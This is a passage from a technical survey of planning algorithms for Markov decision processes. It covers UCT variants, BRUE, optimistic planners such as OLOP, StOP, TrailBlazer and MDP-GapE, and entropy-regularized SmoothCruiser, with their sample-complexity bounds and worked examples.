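(Σ (n_a/n) × q_a^p)^(1/p), with the sum running over all actions

The power mean equals the ordinary average for p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. In the eight-episode example of UCT, left averaged 0.467 over three tries and right averaged 0.740 over five, so the power mean at the root is 0.64 for p = 1, 0.65 for p = 2 and 0.71 for p = 10. A suitable p can reduce the bias that Coulom measured in plain averages without relying entirely on the action with the luckiest results.

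*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) used power means for problems with random transitions and a continuum of actions. It proved that the error falls as n^(−ζ) for some ζ below 1/2, assuming that similar actions have similar values. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) kept the rate of 1/√n for a planner that allows for errors in its simulator by planning for the worst model within a set distance of it. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) obtained the same rate for an objective that penalises variable outcomes, with a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of risk aversion.

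Power means don't help on the D-chain. A power mean never exceeds the largest value it averages, so until the planner finds the goal, continuing still looks at least 1/D worse than exiting. With the same square-root bonus, the recursion is unchanged and still gives 2^1,044 episodes.

### Chang's objections

Hyeong Soo Chang, who developed the 2002 adaptive sampling planner, considered even the repaired theory disappointing. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, compared it with a much simpler method that treats each complete policy as one slot machine and runs UCB1 over all of them. Each policy's payoffs have a fixed mean, so the ordinary UCB1 theorem applies, and the error falls as ln(n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. This result also holds when transitions are random.

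The drawback is the number of policies. A deterministic process of H steps has A^H action sequences to try, much as in Flat-UCB. With random transitions, it can have as many as A^(SH) policies, which is 2^150 for 10 states, two actions and 15 steps. Chang does not recommend the method for practical use, but intends the comparison to show that the convergence rate can't explain why UCT works well in applications.

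Chang estimates that the constant C in Shah and colleagues' theorem is of order HA/Δ², which is polynomial in the horizon. But the estimate depends only on the MDP and leaves out the planner's own constants, such as β. On the 32-level D-chain, where the smallest gap Δ is 1/32, the estimate would give C = 65,536 and an error below 1/32 after 2^42 episodes.

Chang also objects to Shah and colleagues' assumption that the best action is unique, since many problems have ties, for example when two actions lead to the same result in either order. Another objection is that, with random transitions, the planner has to store and update every state it reaches, so in the worst case its time and memory depend on the number of states. If a state is very valuable but rarely reached, the planner must also visit its parent very often before it can estimate the state's value reliably.

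### Cumulative and simple regret

UCB1 keeps cumulative regret low, but as Coulom had pointed out, a bad move in a simulation does no harm if the program finally plays a good one. A planner should instead minimise simple regret, the expected loss from the one action it recommends.

The two aims conflict. With two machines whose means differ by Δ, playing each n/2 times and then choosing the one with the higher average gives an error probability of at most exp(−nΔ²/2). For means of 0.9 and 0.6, this bound is about 3 × 10^(−20) after 1,000 plays. UCB1 plays the worse machine only about ln(n) times, so it learns little more about it as n grows, and its error probability falls only as a power of n. Sébastien Bubeck, Munos and Gilles Stoltz showed that in bandit problems, lower cumulative regret can mean higher simple regret.

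Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Doing Better Than UCT*, applied this to tree search by using different rules at different depths. At the root, where the planner recommends an action, their rule minimises simple regret. At deeper nodes the planner mainly needs good value estimates, so it keeps UCB1. They tried two rules for the root. One spends half the time on the action with the best average and the other half exploring the rest, which makes simple regret fall exponentially in a bandit problem. The other replaces the logarithm in UCB1 with a square root, which again gives a bonus proportional to √(√t/s).

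At least one of the two rules did better than UCT at every number of samples on random trees with 16 or 64 actions at the root and on the sailing problem with a 6×6 lake. UCT was also more sensitive to the exploration constant, because it does best with a large constant at the root and a smaller one below it.

### BRUE

*Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2012) went further and separated exploration from estimation throughout the tree. At every node below the root, the planner has to identify the best action and estimate its value for use in the nodes above. UCT uses every episode for both tasks, so trying a bad action helps to identify the best one, but the low payoff also distorts the averages of all the nodes above.

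Their planner, BRUE, gives each part of an episode a single purpose. It works as follows:

1. Choose a switching depth, which cycles through all depths from H to 1.
2. Pick actions uniformly at random up to and including the switching depth.
3. After that, always take the action with the highest estimated value.
4. Use the reward collected from the switching depth onwards to update only the action taken at that depth.

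A random choice near the root never lowers the estimates there, because BRUE doesn't update them in that episode. Feldman and Domshlak proved that the simple regret and the probability of recommending a wrong action both fall exponentially with the number of episodes. The bound becomes informative only after a number of episodes exponential in H, but for UCT this initial phase can take a number of episodes that grows as nested exponentials, as in the D-chain.

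On the 32-level D-chain, one episode in 32 explores all the way to the last decision, and each of these reaches the goal with probability 1/2^32. BRUE therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 episodes to find the goal. The averages higher up still include older, lower payoffs, and outweighing them at every level takes roughly 32 times as many episodes, or about 4 × 10^12 in total, which is about a thousand times the number of leaves.

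Exploring uniformly is a disadvantage when time is short. In *Monte-Carlo Planning* (2013), Feldman and Domshlak reported that, on problems from a planning competition, BRUE often did worse than planners with weaker guarantees because it does not prioritize finding a reasonable action quickly. The original BRUE builds pieces of the tree at all depths and connects them later. Feldman and Domshlak changed it to grow one connected tree from the root, so that information reaches the root sooner. A further version expands a leaf only when a rough estimate of its value is no longer good enough. Both new versions keep the exponential rate.

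### UCT in practice

UCT's defenders can point out that few real problems resemble the D-chain, where each step along the best path makes the available alternatives worse until the end. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) studied UCT in chess and in artificial games, partly to compare its typical behaviour with the known worst case. UCT consistently beat minimax search, the traditional method for chess, when neither had any knowledge of the game. Adding a function for evaluating positions improved UCT considerably.

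UCT also improves its recommendation from the first episode, whatever its theoretical guarantees. For this reason, Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, accepted that the D-chain result is mostly of theoretical interest. They also credited UCT with a practical advantage they had not seen anyone mention, which is that it converges to the right action without a problem-specific parameter.

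But they doubted that UCT deserved its popularity. The successful programs they examined all combined it with other aids, such as RAVE in Go, and these seemed to contribute more than the UCB1 rule. The developers of MoGo had judged RAVE's value estimates to be worth several thousand episodes of UCT. Many later projects had adopted UCT simply because earlier ones had done well with it. UCT's speed also depends heavily on the exploration constant, and in one strategy game extensive tuning found no single value that worked well in all states.

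Domshlak and Feldman tested UCT on the sailing problem without the leaf values it had in the 2006 tests, using 300 instances each of 10×10 and 20×20 grids. UCT did about as well as flat Monte-Carlo search, which rates each first action by playing at random afterwards. BRUE overtook UCT fairly quickly, and the version of BRUE with selective expansion was better than UCT from the start. They also tested the algorithms on five problems from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with an average of five seconds of planning time. UCT and flat Monte-Carlo search again had similar overall scores, and the selective version of BRUE came first on all five problems.

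## 2008 to 2020: planners that expand only promising branches

UCT follows the action with the highest score, but on the D-chain that score stays below the true value for a very long time. In a deterministic MDP, a planner can instead compute a true upper bound, because discounting limits how much reward an unexplored branch can still contain. Hren and Munos (2008) built a planner on this bound in *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems*. They wanted to find the best way to explore a look-ahead tree when computing time is limited and the planner may not know the limit in advance.

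An optimistic planner explores the branch that could still turn out best. This principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, also underlies UCB1 and UCT. *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) surveys its use in optimization and planning.

### Expanding the most promising leaf

Suppose the d actions that lead to a leaf have earned a discounted reward of u. Later rewards can add anything from 0 to γ^d/(1−γ), so the best total obtainable through this leaf lies between

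u and u + γ^d/(1−γ)

The planner picks the leaf with the highest upper bound and calls the simulator once for each of the A actions there, which replaces the leaf with A new leaves. It repeats this until time runs out. In Leurent and Maillard's version, it then returns the first action on the path with the highest lower bound, u.

In an example with two actions, left and right, and γ = 0.5, left earns 0.5 at the root and right earns 0.4. After left, the next action earns 0.1 if it is left and 0.2 if it is right. After right, these rewards are 1 and 0, and after right and then left, they are 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives the lower and upper bounds of the two new leaves after each expansion.

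| Expansion | Node | New leaf, left | New leaf, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| 2 | left | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 4 | right, left | 1.125 to 1.375 | 0.925 to 1.175 |

The planner tries left first because its upper bound is 1.5. Expanding left shows that no continuation of it can earn more than 1.1, so the planner switches to right. After the fourth expansion, the path right, left, left has already earned 1.125, which is more than any path through left can earn. Right is therefore the best first action, whatever rewards lie deeper in the tree. The search takes 8 simulator calls, while a breadth-first search needs 14 to prove the same thing because it has to complete the third level.

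The planner's loss is also bounded if it stops early. After three expansions it would return right, which is worth at least 0.9, while left is worth at most 1.1, so the loss would be at most 0.2.

### Counting the nodes worth expanding

The planner never expands a node that is clearly bad. Some leaf always lies on an optimal path, and its upper bound is at least v*(s₀). The leaf that the planner picks has an upper bound at least as high, so if its depth is d,

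u ≥ v*(s₀) − γ^d/(1−γ)

At depth d, the planner therefore expands a node only if the best value achievable through it is within γ^d/(1−γ) of the optimal value. Let n_d be the number of nodes at depth d that meet this condition. The effective branching factor κ is the upper limit of n_d^(1/d) as d grows, which is roughly the factor by which n_d grows per level in the long run. It lies between 1 and A.

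By the same inequality, the planner has found a path within ε of optimal when it first expands a node at depth H. Before that, it expands at most n₀ + n₁ + … + n_(H−1) nodes, so the number of simulator calls is on the order of κ^H instead of A^H.

With ten actions, κ = 1.5 and H = 44, κ^H is about 6 × 10^7, while the full tree has 10^44 leaves. If n_d were exactly 1.5^d at every depth, the planner would make about 1.1 billion calls, which takes 19 minutes at a million calls per second. For accuracy ε, the number of calls grows as a power of 1/ε with exponent ln κ/ln(1/γ), which is 3.8 at γ = 0.9, compared with 21.9 for the full tree.

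For any κ above 1, planning time is still exponential in the horizon. At γ = 0.99 and H = 688, κ^H is about 10^121 for κ = 1.5. Keeping it below a billion at that horizon requires κ to be less than about 1.03.

κ is close to 1 when there is a single optimal path and the rewards quickly expose any departure from it. Szörényi, Kedenburg and Munos (2014), in *Optimistic planning in Markov decision processes using a generative model*, give the example of an optimal path that earns 1 at every step, while every step off it earns less. The leaf on the path then always has the highest possible upper bound, 1/(1−γ), and the planner follows the path straight down with about AH calls. At the other extreme, if all paths are equally good, the planner can't rule out any of them and κ = A, even though any action would be correct.

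The planner doesn't need κ as an input, and κ is usually unknown beforehand because it depends on the optimal values the planner computes. A user can tell from the bounds how good the current answer is but can't predict how long a better one will take.

### When κ = 1 is not enough

If κ = 1, the number of candidates per level grows more slowly than any exponential in the depth. If that number also grows at most polynomially with depth, the total computation is polynomial in H as ε shrinks with γ fixed. But H also grows as γ approaches 1, and in that case κ = 1 doesn't guarantee that the computation stays polynomial.

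Suppose there are two actions, and every step on the optimal path earns 0.6 while every step after leaving it earns 0.5. A wrong branch loses 0.1 per step, but its unexplored part might earn 1 per step. The planner has to search the branch until discounting makes those possible rewards too small to make up for the loss. That takes about 15 levels at γ = 0.9 and 160 at γ = 0.99, regardless of the tree's depth. The number of candidates per level therefore stays bounded, and κ = 1 in both cases. But the planner expands about 16,000 nodes under the first wrong action at γ = 0.9, and about 7 × 10^47 at γ = 0.99, before it reaches depth H on the optimal path.

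The planner can therefore run in time polynomial in H as γ approaches 1 only if the number of candidates at each level has a limit that doesn't grow exponentially with 1/(1−γ). The case of the path that earns 1 at every step meets this condition, because the planner never expands a node off that path.

### Random transitions: pruning a sampled tree

When actions have random outcomes, a plan must specify an action for every state that may come up, so a single path is not enough. *Optimistic planning for Markov decision processes* (Buşoniu and Munos, 2012) extended optimistic planning to this case. Its planner takes the possible next states and their probabilities from a known model. It works better when some next states are much more likely than others, because it can ignore branches that the process will hardly ever enter. *Optimistic planning for sparsely stochastic systems* (Buşoniu, Munos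 and colleagues, 2011) used a similar planner to control a simulated HIV infection with drugs whose effectiveness varied at random.

A planner that has only a simulator must estimate the transition probabilities from samples. Walsh, Goschin and Littman (2010), in *Integrating Sample-Based Planning and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added pruning to sparse sampling. Their planner, forward-search sparse sampling (FSSS), still averages over m sampled next states per action, but it uses lower and upper bounds on the values to skip branches that can't affect the decision. Like sparse sampling, it works even when there are infinitely many possible next states. Asmuth and Littman (2012) used FSSS to act near-optimally in an unknown MDP, where the planner searches over what the agent might learn as well as over states. Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich (2015), in *Progressive abstraction refinement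 for sparse sampling*, used FSSS as the basis for a planner that groups states together.

Pruning doesn't improve the worst case. According to Szörényi and colleagues, FSSS has the same bound as sparse sampling, and this bound is tight, so the work required grows faster than any power of 1/ε even if every state has only one action.

With one action, the planner has nothing to prune and only has to estimate an expected reward. At γ = 0.9, averaging 74,000 simulated episodes of 79 steps gives the 79-step value to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. This takes fewer than six million simulator calls. Sparse sampling, with the settings of the earlier worked example, makes about 10^848 calls because it needs an accurate value for every sampled state.

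### OLOP: fixed sequences of actions

Bubeck and Munos's planner OLOP, from *Open Loop Optimistic Planning* (2010), compares fixed sequences of actions, which the agent would carry out whatever states it reached, so it does not branch over next states. With a budget of n simulator calls, it runs episodes of about ln n/(2 ln(1/γ)) steps, or 66 steps for a million calls at γ = 0.9.

Before each episode, OLOP computes an upper bound on the value of every action sequence. Each prefix of h actions gives one bound, which is the sum of the discounted average reward of each step, a UCB1-style bonus for each step, and the tail γ^h/(1−γ). Longer prefixes have smaller tails but larger bonuses, because OLOP has tried them less often. OLOP therefore uses the smallest bound over all prefix lengths as the sequence's bound, and runs the sequence with the highest one. After the last episode, it returns the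 action it tried most often as the first step.

To bring the expected loss down to ε, OLOP needs a number of calls of order

(1/ε)^max(2, ln κ/ln(1/γ))

up to logarithmic factors, where κ now counts near-optimal sequences. The exponent is 2 when κ is at most 1/γ², which is 1.23 at γ = 0.9. This is the usual cost of averaging noisy rewards. Bubeck and Munos also proved that no planner can improve on the worst case, κ = A, by more than logarithmic factors. Trying all sequences equally often does just as well there, so optimism only helps when few sequences are near-optimal.

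OLOP's guarantee compares it with the best fixed sequence of actions, but a policy that reacts to the state can do much better. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where only left gives a reward or to one where only right does. Such a policy collects the reward every time, while a fixed sequence collects it only half the time. When transitions are deterministic, the best fixed sequence does as well as the best policy, so OLOP suits deterministic processes with noisy rewards. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* presents a later planner for that setting.

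### StOP: comparing whole policies

StOP, the planner of Szörényi and colleagues, compares policies that react to the state. It requires that each action have at most B possible next states, for some finite B. It keeps a set of partial policies, each prescribing an action for every state it may reach in the first d steps. To get an upper bound on a policy's value, StOP averages the returns of sampled episodes and adds the sampling error and the tail γ^d/(1−γ). It runs enough episodes to make the sampling error no larger than the tail.

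In each round, StOP finds the most promising policy for the leading first action and for its strongest rival. It picks one of the two, choosing the rival's only if that is the shallower, and replaces it with all its one-step extensions. It stops when no rival can be more than ε better than the leader. With high probability, the number of simulator calls is at most of order

(1/ε)^(2 + ln κ/ln(1/γ))

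apart from a term in the exponent that vanishes as ε shrinks. Here κ lies between 1 and AB and counts only states that near-optimal policies reach with non-negligible probability. If each action nearly always leads to the same next state, the cost is therefore almost as low as in a deterministic process. And if there is a choice only at the root, κ = 1 and StOP needs about 1/ε² calls, like plain averaging over episodes.

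The bound covers simulator calls but not the planner's own computation. With two actions and two next states per action, a six-step policy specifies an action at each of 63 nodes, so there are 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18, policies. Szörényi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic algorithm cannot be run efficiently. They give a faster version in their supplement but do not analyze its running time.

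### TrailBlazer: noisy answers where they are enough

Grill, Valko and Munos (2026, first presented in 2016), in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, wanted a planner that would need no more samples than plain averaging where there was no decision to make. Their planner, TrailBlazer, estimates v*(s₀) to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It can also estimate q* for each action. It doesn't select actions by their highest upper bound, because balancing the bounds of all actions would take too many samples.

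TrailBlazer is a recursive procedure that distinguishes bias from noise. Bias is systematic error, such as the error from cutting off the search, while noise comes from random sampling. Averaging many independent answers largely cancels the noise but not the bias. Each recursive call therefore specifies a maximum bias b and a number m, and the answer is allowed to be about as noisy as an average over m episodes.

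The procedure for a state-action pair is:

1. If b is at least 1/(2(1−γ)), return 1/(2(1−γ)). This is the midpoint of the possible values, so it can't be off by more than b.
2. Otherwise, take m sampled next states, reusing stored samples where possible.
3. For each distinct next state, make a recursive call with maximum bias b/γ and with m replaced by the number of times the state occurs in the sample.
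4. Return the average reward plus γ times the average of the answers.

For a state, the procedure compares the actions:

1. Request estimates for the actions, with more samples and less bias each time.
2. Drop an action when its upper confidence limit falls below another action's lower limit.
3. If only one action remains, request its value with the original m and b, and return that.
4. If several remain but their estimates are all precise enough for b, return the highest estimate.

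The planner starts at the root with a permitted bias of b = ε/2 and with m = ln(1/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²). The permitted bias grows by a factor of about 1/γ per step, so the recursion ends at roughly the effective horizon.

Suppose again that there is only one action and next states never repeat. The planner draws m next states from the root and estimates the value of each with m set to 1, so it draws only one next state at each later step until the horizon. It therefore simulates exactly as many episodes as it drew next states at the root, using on the order of 1/ε² simulator calls.

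Decisions require more samples. If the best action beats the next best by Δ, the planner needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples of each to tell them apart. After deciding, it goes back to the m samples that the call requested, because extra samples would add work at lower levels without making the final average more reliable. But several close decisions on the same path multiply the number of samples needed, since each one requires repeated estimates from the levels below, which contain further decisions.

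### TrailBlazer's two bounds

If each action has at most B next states, TrailBlazer needs with high probability at most on the order of

(1/ε)^max(2, ln κ/ln(1/γ))

calls, again up to logarithmic factors and a vanishing term in the exponent. Here κ is the growth rate of the number of near-optimal nodes and lies between B and AB. Grill and colleagues write it as B times a factor for the actions. In the worst case with two actions, two next states and γ = 0.9, the exponent is 13.2, compared with 15.2 for StOP. But κ can't fall below B here, because the analysis counts all next states, however unlikely. StOP's bound can therefore be the better one when transitions are nearly deterministic.

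The definition of a near-optimal node is also very broad. At γ = 0.9 it includes every node within 27 steps of a wrong choice, however bad the choice was. This doesn't affect κ, which describes growth at great depth, but it can make the constant in front of the bound enormous.

A separate theorem covers infinitely many next states. The expected number of calls is then of order

(1/ε)^(2 + ν)

up to logarithmic factors, where ν ≥ 0 measures how common close decisions are on near-optimal paths. Grill and colleagues knew of no earlier polynomial bound for this case. The best case is ν = 0, where planning costs about 1/ε², the same as averaging. It occurs if the gap between the best two actions is never smaller than some fixed Δ in near-optimal states. Small gaps are also harmless if they are rare enough, for example if the probability of reaching a next state with a gap below x is at most of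 order x³.

When close decisions are too common, ν is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. This happens, for example, if every state has two equally good actions. Either would be a good choice, but the planner can never rule one out, so it has to estimate both to the required accuracy at every level. The number of simulator calls then has the same (1/ε)^O(ln(1/ε)) form as for sparse sampling. The 2023 method of Beck and colleagues is polynomial in 1/ε even in this case.

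### MDP-GapE and the exponents compared

Jonsson and colleagues returned to simple episodes with their planner MDP-GapE, which also assumes at most B next states per action. It keeps lower and upper bounds on the value of every action in the tree. It computes the upper bounds with the most favourable next-state probabilities consistent with the samples, and the lower bounds with the least favourable.

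At the root, the planner compares its current best guess with the strongest challenger and tries whichever has the wider interval. Further down, it always follows the highest upper bound. It stops when the challenger's upper bound exceeds the best guess's lower bound by less than ε. For a process of H steps, the number of calls is with high probability at most of order

H²B(AB)^(H−1) × Σ 1/max(Δ_a, ε)², with the sum running over all actions a at the root

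up to logarithmic factors. Here Δ_a is the loss from taking action a first, or for the best action its lead over the second best. A clear difference between the first actions reduces the cost, but the factor (AB)^(H−1) remains even if every later decision is easy. With two actions, two next states and 44 steps, this factor is about 8 × 10^25. Jonsson and colleagues left a bound in terms of near-optimal nodes to future work.

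For a fixed γ, all of these bounds are polynomial in 1/ε except the bound for FSSS and, when ν is infinite, the bound for TrailBlazer. No bound is polynomial in H for every MDP that its planner covers. The next table gives the exponents of 1/ε and their worst-case values, assuming two actions and, where B appears, two next states.

| Planner | Next states per action | Exponent | Worst case, γ = 0.9 | Worst case, γ = 0.99 |
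|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic optimistic planner | one | ln κ/ln(1/γ) | 6.6 | 69 |
| OLOP (fixed sequences) | any number | max(2, ln κ/ln(1/γ)) | 6.6 | 69 |
| StOP | at most B | 2 + ln κ/ln(1/γ) | 15.2 | 140 |
| TrailBlazer | at most B | max(2, ln κ/ln(1/γ)) | 13.2 | 138 |
| TrailBlazer | infinitely many | 2 + ν | infinite | infinite |
| MDP-GapE | at most B | 2 + ln(AB)/ln(1/γ) | 15.2 | 140 |

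The finite worst-case exponents grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so the computation required is exponential in the horizon. A small κ or ν keeps the exponent low, but the constants in front of the bounds also depend on γ and can also grow exponentially, as in the example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5.

### Which planners finish

Jonsson and colleagues tested MDP-GapE on 200 random MDPs, each with 200 states, five actions, two possible next states per action and γ = 0.7. The table compares the number of simulator calls MDP-GapE made with the number sparse sampling would need.

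| ε | H | MDP-GapE, median | MDP-GapE, maximum | Sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6,300 | 19,000 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 55,000 | 220,000 | 10^13 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 340,000 | 2.3 million | 3 × 10^16 |

The number of calls grew roughly as (1/ε)^3.9, while the bound allows an exponent of about 8.4. The loss never exceeded ε, and at ε = 1 the largest loss was 0.06. But the planner used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these runs. The horizons were also short, at six to ten steps.

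Grill and colleagues had described TrailBlazer as easy to implement and numerically efficient, but it did not finish in the same setting at ε = 1, partly because of the constants in its elimination rule. With these values of γ and ε, it must request at least 22,000 estimates of each root action before it can drop any, and many of these requests lead to similar comparisons deeper in the tree. Jonsson and colleagues did not implement StOP because storing its policies takes a lot of memory even for moderate horizons. Leurent and Maillard considered both TrailBlazer and StOP intractable in practice.

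Jonsson and colleagues tested MDP-GapE against UCT, BRUE and KL-OLOP, a version of OLOP with tighter confidence bounds, using a fixed budget of simulator calls. All four ran without difficulty, and MDP-GapE compared favourably with the others when the budget was large.

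## 2019: entropy bonuses make planning polynomial in the accuracy

TrailBlazer needs many simulator calls to choose between actions whose values are close, even though it hardly matters which one it picks. This problem disappears if the objective rewards mixing nearly equal actions. At NeurIPS 2019, Grill and colleagues, including all three developers of TrailBlazer, presented SmoothCruiser, a planner for MDPs with such an objective. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ simulator calls to reach accuracy ε, and the exponent does not depend on the discount factor.

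### A bonus for randomizing

An entropy-regularized MDP adds a bonus to the reward at every step. If the policy picks action a with probability π(a), the bonus is λ times the entropy

−Σ π(a) ln π(a), with the sum running over all actions

The entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln A if it picks uniformly at random. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as soft actor-critic use entropy bonuses to encourage exploration.

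The maximum in the Bellman equation then becomes a smooth function, the log-sum-exp:

v_λ(s) = λ ln Σ exp(q_λ(s,a)/λ)

q_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v_λ(s′)

The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(q_λ(s,a)/λ). Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the smooth maximum is 1.013 and the policy takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, they are 1.598 and 55 per cent. The smooth maximum never exceeds the ordinary maximum by more than λ ln A.

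The smooth maximum, unlike the ordinary maximum, has no kink where two actions tie, so a linear function approximates it well near any point. Its slope with respect to each action's value is the probability of choosing that action.

### Between averaging and sparse sampling

If λ is very large, the bonus outweighs the rewards and the best policy is nearly uniform. The smooth maximum is then the average of the action values plus a constant, so the planner can simulate episodes with random actions and average their rewards, which takes about 1/ε² simulator calls.

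If λ is 0, the smooth maximum becomes the ordinary maximum, and the recursion becomes that of sparse sampling. Grill and colleagues designed SmoothCruiser for intermediate values of λ, where the smooth maximum is nonlinear but close to linear over short distances.

In the earlier example with action values 1 and 0.8 and λ = 1, if the planner underestimates the first value by 0.1, the smooth maximum of its estimates is too low by 0.054. But a linear approximation of the smooth maximum around those estimates, evaluated at the true values, is off by only 0.0012. If the planner underestimates the value by 0.01, the two errors are 0.0055 and 0.000012. The error of the linear approximation shrinks with the square of the estimation error, so the planner only needs to estimate the action values to within about √ε.

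The linear approximation depends on the true action values, which the planner doesn't have. But its slopes are probabilities, so the planner only needs the average of the true values weighted by those probabilities. It can estimate this average without bias by drawing a single action according to the probabilities and following it.

### The procedure

SmoothCruiser estimates the value of a state with a permitted bias b, and it changes its method at the threshold

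θ = λ(1−√γ)/A

It works as follows:

1. If b is at least (1 + λ ln A)/(1−γ), the largest possible value, return 0.
2. If b is smaller than that but at least θ, estimate every action value to within b and return the smooth maximum of the estimates.
3. If b is below θ, estimate every action value only to within √(θb). Draw one action with the probabilities p(a) that these estimates q̂(a) imply, and call the simulator to get a reward r and a next state. Estimate that state's value, v̂, with permitted bias b/√γ.
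4. Return the smooth maximum of the estimates, minus Σ p(a) q̂(a), plus r + γv̂.

To estimate an action value to within e, the planner averages on the order of 1/e² samples. Each sample is a reward plus γ times an estimate of the next state's value. That estimate may have a bias of up to e/√γ.

The threshold is chosen so that the two error bounds sum to exactly b. The linear approximation is off by at most (A/λ) × θb, which equals (1−√γ)b. Discounting reduces the next state's bias to at most γ × b/√γ = √γ·b.

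### Why the exponent is 4

Below the threshold, an estimate with bias b needs about 1/b estimates with bias √b. Each of these needs about 1/b^(1/2) estimates with bias b^(1/4), and so on. The total number is at most of order

1/b × 1/b^(1/2) × 1/b^(1/4) × … ≤ 1/b²

Each answer has a small bias but is noisy, so the planner averages about 1/ε² of them for each action at the root. This brings the total to 1/ε⁴. In sparse sampling, the permitted error grows by only a constant factor per level, too slowly for the total to be polynomial.

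The full theorem bounds the number of simulator calls by

(c₁/ε⁴) × ln(c₂/δ′) × [c₃ ln(c₄/ε)]^(log₂(c₅ ln(c₂/δ′)))

where δ′ is the failure probability allowed at each step. The probability that the final answer is off by more than ε is at most δ′ times the number of calls, so δ′ has to shrink as that number grows. For a fixed overall failure probability, the bound is therefore slightly weaker than 1/ε⁴. It is of order 1/ε^(4+c) for every c above 0, however small.

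### What the constants hide

The constants are

c₁ = 18λ²(1 + λ ln A)² n_θ / (A²(1−γ)⁴)

c₂ = 2A

c₃ = 1/ln(1/γ)

c₄ = λ(1−√γ)/(γA)

c₅ = 36γA³(1 + λ ln A)² / (λ²(1−γ)⁵(1−√γ)⁴)

Here n_θ is the number of calls the planner makes for a single estimate with bias θ. At that point it has fallen back on sparse sampling, with a depth of

2 ln((1 + λ ln A)/(θ(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ), rounded up

The other parts of the constants grow fairly slowly with 1/(1−γ), but n_θ grows exponentially. The theorem lists the constants as depending only on A, λ and γ, but n_θ also depends on δ′ through a power of a logarithm. The next table gives n_θ for two actions, λ = 1 and δ′ = 0.01.

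| γ | θ | Depth | n_θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 124 | 10^1,208 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 2,214 | 10^34,900 |

SmoothCruiser always makes this many calls, whatever the simulator returns. At γ = 0.9, one such estimate takes far more calls than the 10^872 in the earlier sparse sampling example, although that example allowed a much larger error.

More actions lower the threshold and multiply the work at every level. A smaller λ also lowers the threshold, and n_θ then grows faster than any power of 1/λ. A larger λ has limited benefit because the bonuses also raise the largest possible value. At γ = 0.9, the depth is at least 107, however large λ is.

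Grill and colleagues say that the number of calls approaches 1/ε² as λ grows. This requires subtracting the constant λ ln A from the bonus at every step, which doesn't change the best policy. All values then stay below 10, and the sparse sampling phase disappears once λ reaches about 390. But with λ that large, the best policy never makes one action more than 3 per cent likelier than another.

### Still exponential in the horizon

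SmoothCruiser is therefore polynomial in 1/ε but not in H. The hidden-leaf tree shows that this limitation comes from the problem itself, not just the algorithm. It also shows how regularization avoids Kearns and colleagues' lower bound, whose exponent grows as γ approaches 1.

Without regularization, at γ = 0.9 and with two actions, the hidden reward is still worth more than 0.1 at the root when it is 43 steps away. With λ = 1, a policy that always takes the action leading to the reward loses an entropy bonus of 0.69 at every step. When the reward is 11 steps away, it raises the root's value by less than 0.1, and each further step more than halves this effect. The number of leaves only doubles with each step, so the number a planner has to search grows more slowly than 1/ε.

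As γ approaches 1, however, the reward becomes large enough to justify giving up the bonus over a longer path. At γ = 0.99, a reward 88 steps away raises the root's value by at least 0.6. To estimate that value to within 0.3, any planner has to search a large share of the 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) leaves. This distance grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so for a fixed λ, the number of calls every planner needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

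### Returning to the original problem

The regularized value lies between v* and v* + λ ln A/(1−γ), and it reaches the upper limit if all actions are always equally good. An estimate of v* to within ε therefore requires a λ that shrinks with ε. One natural choice is

λ = ε(1−γ)/(2 ln A)

which limits the shift to ε/2 and leaves ε/2 for the planner's own error. With two actions and γ = 0.9, this gives λ = 0.072ε and θ = 0.00185ε. The planner's permitted error is then 270 times the threshold, so it never gets to use the linear approximation. SmoothCruiser becomes plain sparse sampling, and its cost is again (1/ε)^O(ln(1/ε)).

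Reserving almost the whole error for the shift would bring the planner below the threshold. But θ would still shrink in proportion to ε, and n_θ would grow in the same way. So SmoothCruiser leaves open the 1999 question about unregularized MDPs.

Choosing a good action may require less accuracy than estimating v*. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, studied how much ordinary reward the best regularized policy loses. The standard bound on this loss is proportional to λ. For finite MDPs, they proved a bound of order

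(1/λ)^c × e^(−Δ/λ)

where Δ is the smallest loss from a suboptimal action in any state. If the bonus favours uniform choice, c is at most ln A/(1−γ). They also proved a lower bound that matches this up to a power of 1/λ.

For fixed Δ and γ, λ then only has to shrink roughly as Δ/ln(1/ε), and n_θ grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. But such a gap helps an unregularized planner just as much. Once its estimates are within Δ/2 of the true action values, it picks an optimal action, however small ε is.

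### Later methods and practical use

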